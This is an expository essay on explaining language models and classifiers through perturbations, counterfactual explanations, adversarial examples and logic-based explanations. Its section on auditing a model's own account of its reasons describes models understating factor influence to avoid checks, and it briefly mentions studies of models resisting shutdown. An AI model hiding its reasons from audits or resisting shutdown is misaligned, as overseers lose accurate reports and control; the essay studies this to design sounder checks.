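# Using adversarial perturbations to explain what a language model relies on

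## Perturbations, robustness and what an explanation claims

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model or its input text, made to see how the output changes. Engineers use perturbations to find out how easily a model breaks, and some researchers also use them to explain the model. If a program that sorts reviews changes its verdict when one word is removed, these researchers take that word to be part of the reason for the original verdict. They treat robustness, the degree to which an output stays the same under a stated set of perturbations, as a guide to what the model relies on. Other researchers reply that such tests show how a model breaks, which may differ from how it normally works.

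The dispute arises because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read the internal workings of models, that people design the training procedure without specifying what the model learns. Training produces billions of numbers, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model gave a particular answer. A perturbation at least has a definite result, since the output either changes or does not.

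### From text to probabilities

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function *f* that takes text and returns text. The model's weights, a long list of numbers, determine which function it is. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long.

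A stack of layers then revises these lists. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds to a running total at each position in the text, as Barez and colleagues describe:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one position to another, so an earlier "not" can affect what the model computes at a later "awful". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. The running totals, and everything the layers compute to produce them, are the model's activations. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidates become about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A classifier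 does the same with a short list of labels instead of the vocabulary.

A tester can intervene on the input, the activations or the weights. Interventions on the input usually delete, mask or replace one token at a time and record how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists this among the standard ways of computing an attribution, a score for how much each token contributed. To intervene on the activations, the tester stops the computation partway and overwrites some of them, often with those the model computed on another input, which researchers call patching. Unlike the other two interventions, a change to the weights, for instance through a little extra training, stays in place for every later input.

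Researchers normally use "robustness" to describe a model's output, and how far the activations move is a poor guide to whether the output changes. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) inserted, swapped and mistyped characters in school mathematics problems and compared two models. By the last layer, the activations of Llama-3-8B had moved at least four times as far as those of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama-3-8B still solved 87 to 90 percent of the problems it had solved on clean text, compared with 60 to 72 percent for Phi-3.5.

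### Which changes count

Calling a model robust is meaningful only if we specify which changes it has to withstand. *A*(*x*) denotes the set of altered versions of an input *x* that a test allows. The set may contain every input whose embeddings lie within a distance ε of the original, every sentence made by swapping words for listed synonyms, or every text left after deleting up to three words. The task can also determine which changes are allowed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) splits a request for a decision into the facts of the case and the story around them, then varies the story while holding the facts fixed. A stable model should approve or deny at the same rate across the stories.

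An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by search so that a small change, one inside *A*(*x*), produces a wrong or different output. The search is what separates it from an ordinary corrupted input, and it leads to two quite different measures of robustness:

- Random: the probability that *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) when the tester draws *x′* by chance from *A*(*x*).
- Worst-case: whether *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x′* in *A*(*x*).

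A model can do very well on the random measure and fail the worst-case one, because a single bad input among millions is enough to fail. For example, a ten-word sentence with five permitted synonyms for each word has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million.

In their main tests, Labiosa and colleagues corrupt text randomly at stated rates, such as typos in 5 percent of characters, and they say explicitly that they do not construct worst-case inputs. *Brittlebench* (2026) falls between random and worst-case testing. It groups changes to multiple-choice questions, such as paraphrases or added padding, and measures the largest drop in accuracy that any change in the group causes. All the models it tested were sensitive to these changes. But the measure covers only the changes on its list, and one that was left out could reduce accuracy more.

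Chosen and random changes also have different effects inside a model. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), shifting the activations in a direction chosen for each case repaired 16 of 37 failures, while random directions repaired none in 148 attempts. A tester who had tried only random shifts would have concluded that the failures could not be repaired at that point in the model.

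### Three claims that a test result can support

Suppose that deleting "awful" from a review changes a classifier's output from negative to positive. The sensitivity claim is that the output changes if this part of the input changes, which the experiment directly establishes for this deletion. The reliance claim is that the model classified this review as negative because of "awful". The general claim is that the model usually decides this way on ordinary inputs, and one deletion in one review is very weak evidence for that.

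In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between whether changing A changes B and whether, for a particular input, changing A would have changed B. They also list inferring a global causal role from local sensitivity among the field's common errors. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings. Their division differs from the one used here. If a program always gives the same output for the same text, anyone can rerun the review without "awful" and learn what would have happened for that input, which answers their second question but still supports only a sensitivity claim.

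The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" make "rests on" more exact. A part of an input is necessary for a decision if changing that part changes the decision. It is sufficient if the decision stays the same as long as that part remains, however we change the rest within the allowed set. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* with a hate speech detector and the sentence "I hate women". In a good detector, "women" is fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should not be sufficient, because just mentioning women is harmless.

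They turn both properties into probabilities by masking sets of words, filling the gaps with a text generator and counting how often the verdict changes. They use a generator because deleting words tends to leave broken sentences. Such sentences are off-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on or normally receives, so the verdict may change because the text is odd rather than because a word is missing. Masking experiments have since made this worry central to the debate.

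An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Sun stresses that faithfulness is separate from plausibility, since an explanation can persuade people while misdescribing the computation. Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. For explanations that highlight words, they commonly test comprehensiveness (delete the highlighted words and see whether the model's confidence drops) and sufficiency (keep only those words and see whether the prediction stays the same). Both tests are themselves perturbation tests, so they can't provide independent evidence to someone who doubts that perturbations reveal what a model relies on.

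### The words "awful" and "terrible", and the string "zx"

A very small classifier shows how sensitivity can differ from reliance. It outputs "negative" if a review contains "awful" or "terrible" and "positive" otherwise, except that the string "zx" anywhere in the review always makes the output "positive". These rules are the whole program, so we know what each decision relies on. For example, the classifier outputs "negative" for the review "The soup was awful and the service terrible."

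| Change to the review | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Delete "soup" | Negative |
| Delete "awful" | Negative |
| Delete "terrible" | Negative |
| Delete "awful" and "terrible" | Positive |
| Insert "zx" | Positive |

Deleting one word at a time gives every word in the review a score of zero. "Awful" looks as irrelevant as "soup", although "awful" and "terrible" are the only words in the sentence that the verdict depends on. Neither word is necessary by itself, but each is sufficient if the allowed changes only delete words or swap them for neutral ones. If the tester may also insert strings, neither word is sufficient, because "zx" overrides both.

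Writers on causation call this pattern overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one throw is removed, but it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it.

Testing words in combination helps, but only partly. The necessity score of Balkır and colleagues averages over sets of words that change together and gives a set of *k* words a weight of 1/*k*. Suppose a review consists only of "awful" and "terrible", with neutral replacements and each set drawn once. Changing "awful" alone has weight 1 and leaves the verdict as it was, while changing both words has weight ½ and flips it. The score for "awful" is therefore ½ divided by 1½, or one third, compared with zero when it is tested alone.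 Each word seems to matter less as more words support the same verdict. With *m* such words in the review, any one of which is enough for a negative verdict, the score of each is 1/(2ᵐ − 1), which is one seventh for three words and one thirty-first for five.

Overdetermination may be easier to detect in real models than in this program. Mueller cautions that nobody had, as of 2024, shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in a neural network often add up, so each has some effect on the output. A tester who measures the probability of "negative", and not just the verdict, might then see it fall slightly when "awful" is removed. There is better evidence for a related problem, self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a tester has removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that look weak while the model is intact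 but become important once the main ones are removed.

The string "zx" causes the opposite problem. Inserting it flips every negative verdict, so the classifier fails completely on worst-case robustness to insertions. The program's negative verdicts do depend on the absence of "zx". But no ordinary review, good or bad, contains the string, so its absence cannot explain why the classifier judged this one negative instead of positive.

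Whether a test finds the string depends on how the tester searches. A hundred random insertions, drawn from the 676 possible two-letter strings, have about a 14 percent chance of including "zx", while an exhaustive search always finds it. A tester who uses random insertions will therefore probably conclude that the classifier is stable, and one who searches exhaustively will conclude that the same classifier is unstable.

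### The argument in premises

The case for treating robustness as a form of explanation goes roughly as follows.

1. A tester can change one part of a model's input, activations or weights, leave the other parts as they were, and observe the output.
2. If some allowed change to a part alters the output, the output is sensitive to that part. If no allowed change does, the output is robust to changes there.
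3. If the output is sensitive to a part, the model's decision on this input rests on that part. If the output is robust to changes there, the decision does not rest on it. (This is the disputed step.)
4. If decisions rest on the same kinds of part across a fair sample of ordinary inputs, the model usually decides this way.
5. So measuring which changes a model withstands, over a fair sample of ordinary inputs, explains how it usually decides.

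Premise 1 is mostly a matter of access, though it can be difficult to leave the other parts unchanged, since removing a word also changes the sentence's grammar and length. Premise 2 is a definition, and premise 4 raises a familiar sampling problem. Premise 3 links sensitivity to reliance, and the small classifier is a counterexample in both directions. Its verdict relies on "awful" but doesn't change when "awful" is removed, and it is sensitive to "zx" even though no ordinary verdict relies on "zx".

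People often infer that a model relies on whatever it is sensitive to, without defending this disputed step. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) rewords problems while preserving their meaning, and comments that "sensitivity signals reliance on lexical surface form". That may well be right in many cases, but a paraphrase changes several things at once. *Brittlebench* raises the possibility that a paraphrase written by a language model makes a question easier by standardising the wording. A score that changes for that reason is weak evidence of which words the model had relied on before.

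The same gap exists for changes to activations. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, a patch can reproduce an output through components that are dormant or disconnected in the unmodified computation. Such a component is the internal counterpart of "zx". Agreement among several measurements does not settle the matter either. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) found that measures of behaviour and of internal change agreed under adversarial inputs, and treats this as corroborating evidence of disruption, not as proof of a single mechanism.

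Defenders of premise 3 can repair it by being more careful about *A*(*x*). They can handle the redundant words by testing combinations, but a twenty-word review has about a million subsets of words. They can handle "zx" by restricting the allowed changes to text that an ordinary reviewer might write, but they then need a way to identify such text. Some would reject the second repair because they hold that adversarial examples expose features the model really uses.

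*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether reading it helps people predict the model's answers to similar inputs. This test does not assume premise 3. The explanation "it looks for 'awful' or 'terrible'" predicts the model's answer correctly for every ordinary review, while "it outputs 'negative' unless it finds 'zx'" predicts incorrectly for every favourable one. Deleting one word at a time gives the result that no word matters, which provides no basis for predicting the model's answers.

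## The view that the smallest change that flips a decision explains it

A bank's program refuses someone a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have led to an offer. This is a counterfactual explanation, which explains a decision by giving a small change to the input that would have led to a different one. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. An applicant can use one without knowing how the program works. They can contest the refusal if the bank recorded the wrong income, and otherwise they know what income to aim for, at least while the bank keeps the same program.

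Wachter and colleagues take the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. If a person would stop believing *p* on learning that *q* was false, then *q* explains why the person believes *p*, whether or not *q* is a good reason. For example, someone might trust a colleague for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with honesty. In the same way, a counterfactual describes how a program's output depends on its input. We can say that a higher income would have changed a loan decision without having a theory of how income affects repayment.

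The approach also suits the way people explain things to each other. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) is otherwise critical of the approach, but notes that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another, and pick out a few causes from many. Counterfactuals can also handle redundant evidence, because they may change several parts of the input together. In the soup review, no single deletion changed the verdict. The smallest set of deletions that flips it is "awful" and "terrible", the two words the small classifier relied on.

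### Searching for the nearest different decision

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts a model's weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse: they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input *x* until they find an altered input *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered input and *y′* is the score the applicant wanted. The first term is large when the model's score is far from the target, and the second is large when the altered input is far from the original. λ sets the balance between them. In practice, one solves for *x′*, raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, which Wachter and colleagues regard as useful because one applicant may find it easier to change jobs and another to pay off a debt.

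The distance *d* determines what counts as a small change. They suggest

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically lie from the median on feature *k*. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features untouched, so that the result fits into a short sentence.

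They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. For one Black student with a below-average prediction, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be average.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Student's actual data) | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
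| Squared differences | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The network and the student are the same in every row, but the change in the first row requires a grade average of 5.3 on a scale that normally stops at 4. At first the search also returned meaningless values for race, such as −0.3, so Wachter and colleagues ran it once with race fixed at each permitted value and kept the closer solution.

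The counterfactuals change the student's race under all three distances, which is good evidence that the network's prediction for this student depends on race. Wachter and colleagues accept that inference, which is half of the disputed premise, but warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the dependencies.

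### Why the same search also produces attacks

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. This is the same problem as finding a counterfactual, with a different measure of distance. But if an attacker's imperceptible changes to thousands of pixels make a classifier label a picture of a building "car", hardly anyone would say those pixels explain the original label. Browne and Swift call this the explanatory divide.

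The small classifier has the same problem. If the tester counts edits and is allowed to insert strings as well as delete words, flipping the verdict takes two deletions or one insertion of "zx". The smallest change that flips the decision is now the attack, even though the classifier and the search are the same and only the set of allowed changes *A*(*x*) is different.

Wachter and colleagues offer two reasons for the divide. Attacks usually spread tiny changes over many variables, which no one could put into words, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible situation. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers have shown that changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, and such a change is easy to state but explains no more than a change spread over many pixels. Attack images also keep working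 after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world.

They answer that the difference lies in the meaning of what changes. An applicant understands what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. Mathematically, a list of pixel values and a list of meaningful features are the same kind of object, so a better search could not supply the missing meaning. They imagine an explanation based on a unit inside the network that responds to hubcaps: if its activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32, the label would have been "car" instead of "building". When they wrote, it was unsettled whether networks contain many units with such clear meanings.

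This handles "awful" and "zx" well. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that researchers have built attacks on tables of meaningful features and have also produced intelligible counterfactuals for images. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant tricks a lending program by claiming to own two more pets. The number of pets is a meaningful feature, so meaning cannot be what separates attacks from explanations. But Browne and Swift were mainly asking what makes a change explanatory, and "two more pets would have got you the loan" does explain something alarming about the program, which is that its decision can depend on how many pets an applicant claims to own. The objection shows that an input can be both an attack and an explanation, which is consistent with their answer.

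Freiesleben proposes two other differences between adversarial examples and counterfactuals. The first is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. If a classifier of handwritten digits never made a mistake, the nearest image to a given 3 that it labels 9 would be a real 9 that resembles the 3. This classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. The second difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, because a more distant input may include changes that don't affect the decision. If an applicant's salary and gender both change and the program then approves the loan, gender will look like a cause even if the program doesn't use it.

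The argument from the perfect classifier is sound, and it helps explain why searches on images mostly find errors. The space of possible images is so large that the nearest one with a different label usually resembles nothing in the training data, and the model is unreliable on such images. But the distinction doesn't determine which changes explain a decision. Inserting "zx" into the soup review meets both definitions, because it produces a wrong verdict and is also the closest flip. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a form a person can understand, which reintroduces much of what Browne and Swift said.

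Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, asked how far the solutions actually differ. They approximate a model near the input by a straight-line score, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, with the decision changing at zero. DeepFool then moves the input by

−*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

and the method of Wachter and colleagues, with squared distance and λ now multiplying the distance term, moves it by

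−*f*(*x*) *w* / (‖*w*‖² + λ)

When *w* = (3, 4) and the score is −5, DeepFool raises the two features by 0.6 and 0.8. The counterfactual method with λ = 1 raises them by about 0.58 and 0.77, so the two solutions are less than 0.04 apart. The gap shrinks to zero as λ does. It is also proportional to the size of the score, so the methods agree most closely for inputs near the decision boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a nonzero λ at which the two solutions coincide exactly, but this does not follow from their formula. Their general upper bounds on the distance held on all three datasets they tried, which covered income, bail and credit.

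They then ranked the features by how much each method changed them. On the bail data, with a neural network, the rankings from Wachter and colleagues' method and from DeepFool had a correlation of 0.97. A second counterfactual method, which keeps its solutions close to realistic data, had a correlation of 1.00 with an attack that does the same, but only 0.65 with DeepFool. The way a method searches therefore predicted its results better than whether it was meant to explain or to deceive. The setup favoured agreement, since every method used the same distance and could change every feature. Even so, these results make it hard to maintain that the search itself makes a change explanatory. The search shows that the decision is sensitive to the change, and any further claim has to rest on the choice of units, distance and allowed changes.

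### From decisions to generated text

Those choices become harder when the model writes text. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) identifies four difficulties and addresses each one.

1. The output is a whole document, so it is unclear what a different decision would be. They pass each output to a second program, a classifier that scores it for one trait, such as toxicity, and treat the two programs as a single system whose output is a number.
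2. Many earlier methods treat the input as an unordered set of features, while a prompt has order and grammar. They let the user choose the units, for instance words or sentences.
3. Something has to take the place of a removed unit. They mainly use underscores, which signal to the model that the prompt contains something hidden.
4. The same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. They generate many outputs and combine the scores, either as an average or as the share of outputs with the trait.

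An explanation is then a set of units that, when masked, brings the combined score below a threshold, provided that no smaller part of the set would do so. Other researchers take roughly the reverse as the explanation, a set of words that guarantees a decision. The search first checks that the original prompt scores above the threshold, because otherwise there is nothing to explain. It then masks each unit alone, generates a new batch of outputs and records the score. If masking one unit brings the score below the threshold, that unit is an explanation. The search then tries combinations of the remaining units, smaller sets first, and skips any set that contains an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

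The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of distance did in the law student example. Given the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", GPT-2, an older model, wrote stories whose average sentiment over 100 runs was negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average above zero, so the word is an explanation for the negative average. Many of the new stories were still negative, so someone whose threshold was almost no negative stories would need a different explanation and might not find one.

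### Comparing how often a trait appears

In the first of their three case studies, Goethals and colleagues gave news headlines to two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, and had a classifier label the resulting stories as left, centre or right. Given the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", each model wrote a right-leaning story in 8 of 10 runs. A word counted as an explanation if masking it brought that number below 5. Masking "RFK" reduced Llama's count to 3.

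With only ten stories in each batch, the drop from 8 to 3 could be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, if masking made no difference, two batches with eleven right-leaning stories between them would differ by at least this much about 7 percent of the time. The table applies the same calculation to some of their other results, including two from the second case study, on toxic text, where they generated 100 outputs per prompt.

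| Masked word and model | Before | After | Chance of so large a gap if masking did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "RFK", Llama | 8/10 | 3/10 | 7% |
| "Trump", OLMo | 8/10 | 0/10 | 0.07% |
| "Bannon", Llama | 9/100 | 0/100 | 0.3% |
| "Breitbart", OLMo | 6/100 | 1/100 | 12% |

These figures are too favourable, because the search tries every word and reports the successes. Suppose a ten-word headline produces right-leaning stories 70 percent of the time and masking a word has no effect. Each masked version still has about a 5 percent chance of producing fewer than 5 right-leaning stories out of 10, so there is about a 38 percent chance that at least one of the ten versions will. The simplest remedy is to run the winning edit again with new samples. The same caution applies to experiments on whether models resist shutdown, which also compare rates before and after a change of wording.

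Chance cannot explain the results for OLMo on this headline, but the masking itself might. Masking any one of five words brought the count down to 0 or 1, and one of the five was "to". Across all the headlines, the search found an average of 4.77 explanations for OLMo, out of a maximum of five, and nearly all were single words. Perhaps most words in a headline are necessary for a right-leaning story, but it seems at least as likely that a headline with a masked word is off-distribution and makes a small model write something else. Adding underscores without hiding a word would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

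The word "to" also fits poorly with Browne and Swift's answer. Anyone can understand that masking this ordinary English word changed the result, but few people would accept the word as the reason for a story's politics.

### What the case studies found

Goethals and colleagues identified the 20 words most often responsible for flips relative to how often the words appeared. From 21,382 headlines they had not yet analysed, they then selected the 100 richest in these words. These headlines led OLMo to write right-leaning stories 49.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.3 percent for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4 percent.

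This is much better evidence for a general claim than any single flip, since words found on some headlines predicted results on others, and the synonym test kept the topics the same. But it supports a claim about the model and the classifier together. A story that repeats its headline's wording may get a different label because the classifier reacts to the name "Netanyahu", even if the story's slant is the same. Human readers could settle this by judging the stories' slant.

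The other two case studies gave weaker results. For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues built new prompts around five words drawn from their explanations, and OLMo's outputs were toxic 3.0 percent of the time. The rate was 2.3 percent when the five words came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts, and 0.6 percent for the original prompts. Given the spread they report over 100 prompts of each kind, the difference between 3.0 and 2.3 percent is about a third of its standard error, so the experiment doesn't show that the explanations add anything to knowing which prompts are most toxic.

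The third case study masked whole sentences in long story prompts. Negative sentiment often fell from near its maximum to zero when one or two sentences were masked. Paraphrasing the sentences the search had picked lowered average negativity from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also lowered it, to 0.31. This comparison somewhat understates the difference, since in 31.6 percent of cases the random sentence was also one the search had picked.

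Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals are poorly suited to explaining a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the prompt, no masking will lower the score, so the search will return nothing. They point out that an empty result is also informative, because it suggests the lean comes from the system rather than the wording.

### Comparing whole answers without a classifier

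Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, avoid the classifier by asking whether a small change to one token alters the answers in any way. They replace the token with its nearest neighbours, the tokens with the most similar embeddings. For each replacement they sample a set of answers, convert every answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compare the set with answers to the original prompt. Their measure, the energy distance, is

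2 × (average distance between the two sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

A replacement's score is near zero when it changes the answers no more than rerunning the same prompt would. A token's importance is the average score over its replacements, reported with a *p*-value. Replacing a token with a neighbour leaves a more natural sentence than replacing it with underscores, but a neighbour of "California" may be another state, which is a substantial change in a contract.

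In a contract example, the method ranked "agreement" and "California" high and "governed" low, which Rauba and colleagues take as a sign that the model attends to the right terms. They have no independent record of what the model relied on, so they can only compare the ranking with their own expectations. In a clinical example, they conclude that the model is stable because none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. With few samples, failing to detect an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

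They also compared word rankings from seven models on the clinical prompt. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which they describe as relatively well aligned, was only 0.14. Either these models depend on quite different words or the rankings are still noisy, and either way importance scores from one model are a poor guide to another.

### Checking a model's own account of its reasons

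A language model can also simply state which parts of the input influenced its answer, and a tester can use perturbations to check the statement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied what happens when the tester can afford only some of the checks. The model gives each factor *j* a number *p*ⱼ between 0 and 1. The tester replaces the factor several times and records *D*ⱼ, the fraction of replacements that change the answer. The model's score is

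−(sum over factors of (*p*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ)²)

In one illustration, a model picks one of two job candidates and rates the influence of five factors at 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0 and 0.3. Perturbation gives 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the score is −1. The model overstated the influence of a candidate's lateness and understated that of the question's wording.

If the tester chooses what to check without looking at the report, a model maximises its expected score by reporting each factor's true influence. Checking only the factors reported as important seems more efficient, but it lets a model score better by reporting that nothing influences its answer. Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time and the tester makes three replacements per check. Random variation in *D*ⱼ then lowers even a truthful model's score by 0.25/3, or about 0.08, on average each time the tester checks that factor, while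 a model that reports zero for every factor avoids this loss because it is never checked.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the best-scoring report, using influences measured on 4,000 cases. When checks were proportional to reported importance, the agent reported zero importance for 36.9 percent of factors to avoid scrutiny. Checks that were independent of reported importance made it fully truthful, and reserving 10 percent of the budget for them restored truthful reporting for about 98 percent of factors. Five commercial language models switched between hiding and telling the truth in the same way when a table showed them the payoff of each report, but did so much less often when given only a description of the rules. The table experiment mostly shows that models can pick the largest number from a list, so the results are more a warning about how to design checks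 than evidence that current models hide their reasons.

The scheme also judges whether an explanation is true by measuring sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues say that their measure of influence depends on the chosen perturbations, and that replacing one factor at a time misses interactions. In the soup review, "awful" and "terrible" would therefore each have a measured influence of zero. A classifier that accurately rated each word 1 would score −2, while one that wrongly rated both 0 would get a perfect score.

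## The view that an explanation is a set of words that guarantees the decision

A refused loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have changed the decision. The applicant might also want to know which facts were enough for the bank to refuse, whatever else was on the form. Researchers in formal explainability, a field that applies logic and automated proof to machine learning, treat such a set of facts as the explanation. The equivalent for text is a robust explanation, a set of words that, if kept fixed, guarantees the decision under all allowed changes to the other words.

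The whole text is always a robust explanation, since no words remain free to change, so a useful one has to be short. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give definitions for an input *v* that a classifier *f* assigns to class *c*:

- An abductive explanation is a set of features *X* such that *f*(*x*) = *c* for every allowed input *x* that agrees with *v* on *X*, while no smaller part of *X* gives the same guarantee.
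- A contrastive explanation is a set of features *Y* such that *f*(*x*) ≠ *c* for at least one allowed input *x* that agrees with *v* everywhere outside *Y*, while no smaller part of *Y* is enough.

Suppose the tester may only delete words from the soup review. The decision then has two abductive explanations, "awful" alone and "terrible" alone, and one contrastive explanation, both words together. Each word scored zero when words were deleted one at a time, but here each is a complete abductive explanation, and "soup" appears in no explanation of either kind. The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) includes a proof that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one. The two definitions therefore agree on which words are relevant, and they handle redundant evidence correctly.

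They work less well if the tester may replace a word with any string, because changing any free word to "zx" can then flip the verdict. Each of the eight words is then a contrastive explanation by itself, and the only abductive explanation is the entire review. The guarantee is correct, but we learn nothing from it about why the classifier judged the review negative.

### Why every set of one kind meets every set of the other

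An abductive explanation always shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation of the same decision. Suppose an abductive explanation *X* and a contrastive explanation *Y* had no feature in common. Fixing *X* would leave all of *Y* free to change, and changing *Y* can flip the decision, so *X* would not guarantee the decision, as an abductive explanation must.

Conversely, if we fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, the free features don't contain a complete contrastive explanation, so no allowed change to them can flip the decision. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the minimal sets that "hit" (share at least one feature with) every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every abductive one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing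 faulty systems.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connected the idea to attacks. Their theorem concerns rules that hold for a whole model instead of reasons for a single decision. In their example, a model predicts whether a customer will wait for a table in a restaurant. Two conditions guarantee the prediction "wait":

1. The restaurant has some patrons, and the expected wait is at most an hour.
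2. It is the weekend, the prices are below the top band, and the expected wait is at most an hour.

Three conditions guarantee the opposite prediction:

1. It is not the weekend, and the number of patrons is anything other than "some".
2. The expected wait is over an hour.
3. The number of patrons is anything other than "some", and the prices are in the top band.

Every condition in the first list contradicts every condition in the second on at least one feature. If a customer could satisfy a condition from each list, the model would have to make two different predictions for that customer. Anyone who has one complete list can therefore work out the other.

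Huang and Marques-Silva point out that this result does not carry over directly to single decisions. An adversarial example must lie within a distance ε of the original input *v*, while the usual definitions of explanations refer only to sets of features. They therefore restrict both definitions to inputs *x* with ‖*x* − *v*‖ ≤ ε. The features that an adversarial example changes then always contain a contrastive explanation, and the duality still holds.

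### Four words and two sets of allowed changes

The set of allowed changes can completely alter the explanation, even for a simple classifier. Suppose a classifier adds up word scores and outputs "positive" if the total is above 0. In the review "slow but gorgeous film", "slow" scores −1, "but" scores 0, "gorgeous" scores +3 and "film" scores +0.5, for a total of 2.5. The table gives the lowest total the free words can produce under two sets of allowed changes.

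| Fixed words | Each free word can lower the total by 1 | "Gorgeous" can lower it by 3, the others by 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| "gorgeous" | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| "slow", "but" | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| "gorgeous", "film" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "slow", "but", "film" | 1.5 | −0.5 |

When each free word can lower the total by 1, fixing any two words guarantees the verdict, and freeing any three can flip it. This gives six abductive explanations and four contrastive ones, and every pair shares a word with every triple. One of the six pairs is "slow" and "but". Fixing these two words guarantees a positive verdict, even though "slow" counts against it and "but" contributes nothing. This explanation omits "gorgeous", the word that contributes most to the verdict, because "gorgeous" can lose only one of its three points when it is free.

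When "gorgeous" can lower the total by 3 and the others by 0.5 each, holding "gorgeous" fixed is enough to guarantee the decision, and any set that guarantees it must include "gorgeous". Most people would expect this answer. But the classifier and the review are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from allowing a change large enough to cancel the word's contribution.

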